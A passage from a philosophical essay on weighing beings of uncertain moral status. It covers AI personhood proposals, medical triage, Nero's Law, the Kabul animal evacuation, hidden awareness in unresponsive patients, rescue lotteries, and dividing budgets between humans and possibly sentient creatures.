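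A stronger objection comes from another of his examples, a system that can split into 1,000 copies one day and merge again the next. If it split just before the fire, its copies would count for 150 humans, but if all the copies had one share between them, any copy that wanted to live its own life would get almost nothing. Anyone weighting such a system's claim to rescue by its probability of being a person must first decide how many persons it might be.

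There are also more options between full rights and none than the dilemma suggests. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions a proposal by Salib and Goldstein to give AI systems economic rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. It also raises the question of whether some systems that are not persons should have legal protections, as animals do. Rights differ greatly in how much they burden other people. A rule against deleting a possible person to save the price of a subscription is a very small burden, whereas an equal claim to rescue can lead to human deaths. We could therefore grant the least burdensome rights at a low credence and the most burdensome ones only at a high credence. A person who had only the least burdensome rights would still be wronged, so the dilemma remains, but this approach prevents many of the worst wrongs with little burden on others.

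Schwitzgebel thinks that whether to give machines the legal protection dogs have is arguably a more urgent question than whether to treat them as persons, because machines will probably qualify for that protection sooner. In California, torturing a dog can lead to three years in prison. It seems wrong to imprison someone for mistreating a machine unless we are very confident that the machine is conscious. But if we require that much confidence, the law will follow only the theories most sceptical about machine consciousness, and if those theories are wrong, people could cause a great deal of suffering without being punished.

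### Not creating the doubt

Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza have proposed avoiding the dilemma through a "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle". Under this policy, developers should not create a system if it is unclear whether it would deserve moral consideration similar to a human's. They should build either systems that are clearly persons, and treat them accordingly, or systems that clearly are not.

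He raises the main objections himself. The policy could block some of the most advanced AI projects until scientists agree about consciousness, which may never happen. It would also require governments and companies to cooperate more than they are likely to. People may reasonably value what these systems could do, and the systems might have wonderful lives. If developers build them for such reasons, the dilemma returns.

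The policy also needs a threshold for when personhood counts as unclear. A threshold of 1% may rule out a great deal, while one of 30% would allow developers to create systems with a 29% chance of being persons. Like Danaher's similar advice, the policy doesn't help with systems that already exist.

Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, looks for a way to address these risks that doesn't depend on stopping AI research. He is concerned with suffering, which a system could experience without being a person. Because software is easy to copy, trillions of artificial minds could suffer if any can. He thinks an approach to this risk should do as much good as possible, recommend definite actions, take into account how little we know, and be feasible.

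Writing in 2023, Dung argued that better science is not enough by itself. Researchers disagree about theories of consciousness, and designers can build a system that displays any proposed sign of sentience without the processes that sign is supposed to reveal. He also assumed that competition between states, especially the United States and China, made a general halt to AI research very hard to achieve, though he allowed that small, local changes of direction might be feasible. The same reasoning counts against the Excluded Middle policy to the extent that it would stop the most advanced projects everywhere.

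Dung favours a hybrid that combines maximising expected value with deliberation, informed by science, about what to do. Expected value takes account of the number of minds that might suffer, which a committee might find hard to imagine. But with trillions of possible copies, a tiny, unreliable credence can determine the result, as in the case of the microbes, and people deliberating together can ask whether that credence deserves any trust. If maximising expected value meant preserving a trillion copies of a program, but a panel thought the money should go to a hospital, anyone using the hybrid would need to know which to follow.

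## Triage, lotteries and shared budgets

Hospitals sometimes have to choose whom to save, and they have a procedure for it. Triage is the sorting of patients when there are too many to treat at once. The details vary, but after a train crash it might go like this:

1. Staff briefly examine everyone, including people who look past saving.
2. They judge how soon each patient will die or get worse without treatment.
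3. They judge how much treatment would help, and how much time and equipment it would take.
4. They treat patients in the resulting order. Those who will probably die whatever anyone does get pain relief and comfort.
5. They examine people again as conditions change, so a patient can move up or down the list.

Triage does not always put the most badly hurt patient first. If surgery would raise one patient's chance of survival from 10% to 90% and another's from 1% to 5%, the surgeon should start with the first patient, who gains 80 percentage points, although the second is closer to death. Triage plans also have to serve other aims. *COVID-19, disability and the context of healthcare triage in South Africa* mentions staffing, the duty to care, fair distribution among people with different health needs, and the health system's ability to recover after a disaster.

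A patient in triage can receive full consideration and still come last. A man with a broken wrist may wait six hours, but a nurse has examined him, and he will move up the list if he collapses. A rescuer who puts a beetle last can treat it the same way, by considering what it might lose and helping it when nobody else needs rescuing.

The analogy fails because a medic may not know whether a patient will live, but she knows that the patient matters. If a dog from the train had the same wound as one of the passengers, the five steps would give it the same place in the queue, because none of them involves judging how much a dog's life matters or whether the patient can feel. Anyone who uses triage to rank humans and beetles has to add those judgments, and medical practice doesn't support any particular way of making them.

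Being last in line can also be much worse for an animal than for a human patient. A man with a broken wrist will see a doctor once the urgent cases have been treated. But some human somewhere always needs help, so an animal that must wait for every human will never get any.

Medical triage is controversial when it seems to rank patients by their mental abilities. According to *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks*, a 2020 draft protocol for Ontario excluded patients with a predicted risk of death above 80%, and counted people with severe cognitive impairment among them. An open letter objected that this gave disabled people lower priority. Critics found the draft discriminatory even though its stated ground was survival, not the worth of anyone's life. People who put humans before animals because humans have more complex minds therefore can't rely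 on triage to support their view, since that is close to the kind of ranking critics of triage most want to keep out.

### A police dog and an empty ambulance

Massachusetts has a law for one simple conflict between humans and animals. In April 2018, Sergeant Sean Gannon died and his police dog, Nero, was severely injured but survived. New Bedford Guide's *Massachusetts Gov. Baker expected to sign Nero’s Law this week* (2022) reports that Nero had to go to an animal hospital in the back of a police cruiser, although several ambulances at the scene were empty.

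Under the resulting statute, *Mass. General Laws c.111C § 9A* (2022), ambulance crews must treat a police dog injured in the line of duty and take it to a vet. They must not transport the dog if this "would inhibit their ability" to help a person who needs them. The law does not authorise advanced life support for dogs. An earlier bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act allowing humane transportation of K9 partners aka Nero's law*, would have permitted but not required crews to carry dogs when no person needed transport. According to *Nero’s Law*, a page from the animal protection society MSPCA, California, Colorado, Ohio and Wisconsin already had similar laws.

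This is strict priority, but it still benefits the one who comes second. One person who needs the ambulance takes precedence over any number of injured dogs, but a dog can be carried when no person needs it.

Strict priority is harder to apply to people who might need the ambulance later. Suppose driving Nero to the vet takes an ambulance away for 40 minutes, with a 1 in 5,000 chance that someone will die as a result. If even the smallest risk to a human came before a dog's life, no ambulance could ever carry a dog. If the drive would save Nero for certain, a crew that compared expected losses would take him as long as his life was worth more than 1/5,000 of a human's. The statute avoids the problem because its test is whether the trip would inhibit help to a person who requires it, which most naturally means someone in need now. It also lets the state waive the duty where there is a risk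 to public safety.

The law is poor evidence that Massachusetts recognises the moral standing of dogs. A pet run over in the same street would feel as much pain as Nero but have no right to the ambulance. New Bedford Guide complained of callousness towards dogs that risk their lives for the state, so gratitude for their service explains the law at least as well as concern for their suffering.

### The animals at Kabul airport

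It is sometimes hard to tell whether an animal is competing with a person. In August 2021, while Britain was evacuating people from Kabul after the Taliban took the city, the animal charity Nowzad campaigned to get its Afghan staff and its animals out. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Missing in action* (2022) reports that officials had not given the staff priority, but called them forward for evacuation on 25 August after an intervention whose source the committee could not trace. It also reports that the staff could not enter the airport, and that on 28 August the charity's founder, Pen Farthing, flew out with the animals as the only passenger on a private aircraft with 230 seats.

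The government said it had not put animals before people, since civilian evacuations had finished by then. Nowzad (2022) says it never sought special treatment and that donations paid for the whole operation, which brought out 68 cats, 94 dogs, and 67 staff and close relatives. The committee blamed the government for letting a media campaign absorb its resources, and did not criticise the charity.

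A Foreign Office whistleblower disputed the government's account in *Written evidence submitted by Raphael Marshall (AFG0038)*. He estimates that 75,000 to 150,000 people applied to the scheme he worked on and that fewer than 5% of them received any help. He claims that helping the animals directly traded off against helping people in danger. He says the government could charter more planes, but there were too few soldiers to bring people through the crowd and too little room in the airport. Soldiers who escorted dogs could have escorted families instead.

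Marshall is right that the empty seats are irrelevant. The animals had already taken up staff time while people were still waiting, before they used a runway on 28 August, so the government's reply about timing is inadequate. The officer in charge of the evacuation told the committee that Nowzad had dominated most of his day when the government authorised its evacuation. It is less certain that anyone died as a result. Marshall infers the trade-off from the shortage of soldiers and does not identify a family that lost its place because of the animals.

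He also argues that the animals were in no danger from the Taliban, because another animal charity went on working in Kabul unharmed. If so, flying out the 162 animals saved none of their lives, and the case for doing it was weak even for someone who thinks a dog's life is worth as much as a human's. But this evidence came later, and it doesn't show what would have happened to the animals if everyone who fed them had fled.

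### Patients who cannot respond

Doctors are unsure whether some patients with severe brain injuries can feel, whereas nobody in Kabul or Massachusetts doubted that dogs can. These patients lie still when asked to squeeze a hand, but some of them are aware and cannot move.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested patients with disorders of consciousness at six centres. They gave instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" and measured brain activity with a scanner, scalp electrodes, or both. Of 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in their brain activity.

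The one-in-four figure does not apply to all patients who seem unconscious, because more than half of the 60 who responded already showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The paper's percentages imply that about 28 of roughly 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state responded, or 20%. (*Can she hear me?*, a later paper on the same condition, gives a figure of up to one in four for patients diagnosed as vegetative.) The study's rate varied from 2% to 45% between centres. Half the patients had been injured more than about eight months earlier, so most were not typical intensive care patients. Harvard Gazette's *international study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024) adds that many took part because their families had heard about the research, and that most hospitals cannot offer the test.

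The test also misses many patients. Among 112 people who did follow commands at the bedside, only 38% showed a response in their brain activity. Suppose a doctor thinks it 40% likely that a patient can follow commands, and that the test detects 38% of those who can and never gives a false alarm. After a negative result, the probability is still

> 0.4 × 0.62 ÷ (0.4 × 0.62 + 0.6) = 0.29

Even a patient who really cannot follow commands may be able to feel, because pain does not require the language, memory or sustained attention needed to imagine a game of tennis for several minutes.

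An intensive care bed mostly protects a patient's future, and someone under general anaesthetic has as much to lose by dying as someone awake. A doctor would therefore be wrong to multiply each patient's interests by the probability of current awareness, which might put an alert patient ahead of an unresponsive one with the same chance of recovery. The relevant probability is that the patient will be able to feel again. A beetle is different, because if it cannot feel now, it will not be able to later.

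Hidden awareness still matters in deciding who gets the bed, because triage ordinarily considers how likely a patient is to benefit. Bodien and colleagues cite earlier research that links hidden awareness to faster recovery and a better outcome after a year, so a positive test is evidence that treatment will help. Present awareness matters more directly for pain relief. Doctors rarely have to choose between patients when providing it, and a modest credence that the patient can suffer is enough to justify giving it.

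### Giving everyone a chance

Triage doesn't determine whom to treat first when two patients have the same needs and prospects. A hospital could then toss a coin, and some philosophers think lotteries should be used much more widely.

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek imagines a drug that can save either one person who needs the whole supply or five people who each need a fifth of it. He would toss a coin, which shows equal concern for all six by giving each a 50% chance. Like Regan, he argues that no individual suffers the combined loss. The obvious objection is that he would also toss a coin between saving one person and saving a million.

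John Broome's case for lotteries in "Fairness" (1990) allows us to consider how many can be saved. Broome distinguishes a claim, which is a duty owed to a particular person to give them something, from other reasons for them to have it. Fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Two people with equal claims to a cake can each have half, but a kidney can't be divided, so one person's claim goes unsatisfied. A lottery makes this less unfair by at least giving each of them an equal chance. Broome accepts that fairness can be outweighed when a lottery would do too much harm.

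Both philosophers wrote about people whose claims were not in doubt. Applying their arguments to beings that may feel nothing requires a further step that neither article includes.

Suppose a rescuer can save either a person or a creature that has a 20% chance of being sentient and, if sentient, would lose as much as the person. If we treat that probability as the strength of the creature's claim, the claims are 1 and 0.2. A lottery weighted by these claims should then give the person a 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%, chance of being saved, and the creature about 17%. Since the creature has an 80% chance of not being sentient, there is about a 13% chance (0.2 ÷ 1.2 × 0.8) that the person dies to save something that cannot feel.

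| Method | Chance that the person is saved | Chance that the person dies for a being that feels nothing | Expected number of sentient lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the person | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Chances in proportion to credence | 83% | 13% | 0.87 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 40% | 0.6 |

If sixty rescuers each faced this choice with an unrelated creature and held the proportional lottery, they would save about fifty people and ten creatures. Only about two of those creatures would be sentient, so about eight rescuers would have let a person drown to save a creature that wasn't sentient.

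### Fairness to a claimant who may not exist

The best argument for the lottery is that the creature may have a claim as strong as the person's. If it does, a rescuer who always saves whoever is more likely to be sentient gives the creature no chance of rescue, and its low probability of sentience does not reduce the harm to it.

But this argument does not support a 17% chance. The creature should have a 50% chance if it is sentient, because its claim then equals the person's, and no chance if it is not, because it then has no claim. As a compromise, a rescuer could average these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0% = 10%. This would reduce the chance that the person dies to save a creature that isn't sentient to 8%, but the compromise would still be hard to justify to the person.

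A case without animals shows why. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two names on its waiting list. The first belongs to a patient in the next room. The second has a 0.8 chance of being a typing error and a 0.2 chance of belonging to an equally sick patient across town. The surgeon has to choose now, and if she sends the kidney across town and nobody is there, it will go to waste. Hardly anyone would think she has to hold a lottery between the two names. If the patient across town exists, he has been very unlucky, but the surgeon has not treated him unfairly by acting on the evidence she had.

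The same seems true of the creature. Fairness is owed to those who have claims. A rescuer who isn't sure that a claimant exists has a reason to find out and to consider the evidence carefully, but not a duty to gamble with a life that certainly matters. Someone who thinks fairness is very important could reply that the surgeon runs a 20% risk of denying a real claimant a chance. That risk matters, but it has to be weighed against the much larger risk of wasting the kidney.

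Lotteries are more useful when the credences are close. If a rescuer can save one of two strange creatures, and has a credence of 0.20 that one is sentient and 0.21 that the other is, tossing a coin reduces the expected number of sentient lives saved by only 0.005. Nobody can estimate these credences to the nearest hundredth, and rescuers may favour whichever creature has the more human face, a bias that a coin toss removes.

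A proportional lottery that pooled the chances of everyone in a group would also have trouble with large numbers. A person facing 1,000 creatures, each with a 0.2 credence of being sentient, would have a 1 in 201 chance of being saved. An expected value maximiser would give the person no chance, but 1 in 201 would hardly satisfy anyone who thinks the person should come first.

### Dividing a budget

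Most of these rescues are all or nothing for each party. A government or charity with a million dollars can help several groups at once, so it doesn't need a lottery to give each of them something. Whether it should split the money depends largely on how much good additional money does.

Suppose every $1,000 spent on humans does 3 units of good, and every $1,000 spent on some creatures does 10 units if they are sentient and none if they are not. At a credence of 0.2 that the creatures are sentient, spending on them does an expected 2 units of good per $1,000. Each $1,000 moved from humans to the creatures then loses an expected 1 unit, however much has already been moved, so someone who maximises expected value should spend the whole budget on humans. At a credence above 0.3, they should spend it all on the creatures.

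A change in credence from 0.29 to 0.31 could redirect a million dollars, but the two options are nearly equal at such credences. At 0.31, spending on the creatures yields 3.1 units of expected good per $1,000 and spending on the humans yields 3, so leaving everything with the humans gives up only about 3% of the expected good. A charity that wants to divide the money for fairness, or because it doesn't trust its credences, would therefore lose very little expected good here. It would lose more if one option were far better.

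Returns usually diminish, though, because the first $1,000 buys the cheapest and most effective help, and later money has to go to harder problems. Suppose spending *x* thousand dollars on humans does 30 × √*x* units of good, and spending *y* thousand dollars on the creatures does 50 × √*y* units if they are sentient. At a credence of 0.2 that they are, the expected good for the creatures is 10 × √*y*.

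| Spending on humans | Spending on creatures | Expected good |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $0 | 949 |
| $900,000 | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | 894 |
| $0 | $1,000,000 | 316 |

The best division gives the creatures 10% of the money, because at that point another dollar would do the same expected good for either group. Their share is smaller than the 0.2 credence that they are sentient, and it would fall to about 3% if that credence fell to 0.1.

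The answer also depends on what others have already funded. If other donors have spent $900,000 on the humans and only $25,000 on the creatures, the next $1,000 will do about twice as much expected good if it goes to the creatures rather than the humans. A small donor should therefore give everything to the creatures, even though the best division of the whole budget gives the humans nine times as much. So we can learn very little about where the next donation should go from the choice between one human and one creature in a fire.

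Besides paying for research and reducing the risk of waste, fairness may be a reason for a charity to spread its money. Broome's principle applies more directly to money than to lifeboats, since a charity can partly satisfy each claim instead of giving each claimant a chance. As with the lottery, the creatures benefit from this only if they have claims. Some help is also useless in small amounts. A charity that splits the price of one well between two villages could leave both without water.

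### How far humans may favour themselves

Humans control the budgets and spend nearly all of them on humans. Sebo thinks they should spend less on themselves, but he does not think they should stop favouring themselves altogether. He rejects "human exceptionalism", which he defines in Jacobsen's interview *Jeff Sebo on Ethics, Sentience, and the Future of Moral Consideration* as the assumption that humans always matter most and should always take priority.

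Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that in *The Moral Circle* Sebo gives both relational and practical reasons for humans to put themselves first to an extent. The relational reasons are the special duties people may have to their families and to those nearby whom they are well placed to help. The practical reasons are about sustainability. Someone who neglects her own health won't be able to care for others for long, and Sebo thinks that our species, which he considers to be at an early stage of its education and development, likewise has to invest in itself. He expects this to change, and if humans become able to devote most of their resources to nonhumans sustainably, they might have a duty to do so. Until then he favours policies that help both groups, such as ending factory farming.

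The reviewers suspect that Sebo concedes more to common sense than his principles allow. They ask why we should assume that humans may meet their own needs first if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours. They compare his advice to telling a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less. They accept that a soft approach might sometimes work best, but say it is not entirely frank.

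A convenient reason can still be right, and we can test these reasons by asking what they would require when they are inconvenient. The relational ones do fairly well. They support looking after one's own children, but they can also favour a dog over a human stranger, so they give humans no general priority over other species. Sebo also includes duties to those we have harmed. Humans have harmed an enormous number of farmed animals, so someone who took these reasons seriously would have to spend more on chickens.

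The practical reasons are easier to abuse. After a disaster, a hospital might treat an injured nurse before other patients so that she can help treat them. This makes sense only if she goes back to work. Similarly, the need to invest in human development can justify spending on schools and medicine that will make people better able to help other beings later, but not on a second holiday home.

The investment also cannot go on indefinitely. If each generation can say that humanity will be able to do more for animals after a little more development, each can put off helping them for the same reason, and the animals never get anything. To avoid this, Sebo would have to say how developed humans must be before the larger share goes to others, or require humans to give part of that share now. He does ask for at least some sacrifices now, while humans still meet their own needs, but "some" could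 mean a tenth of a budget or a thousandth.
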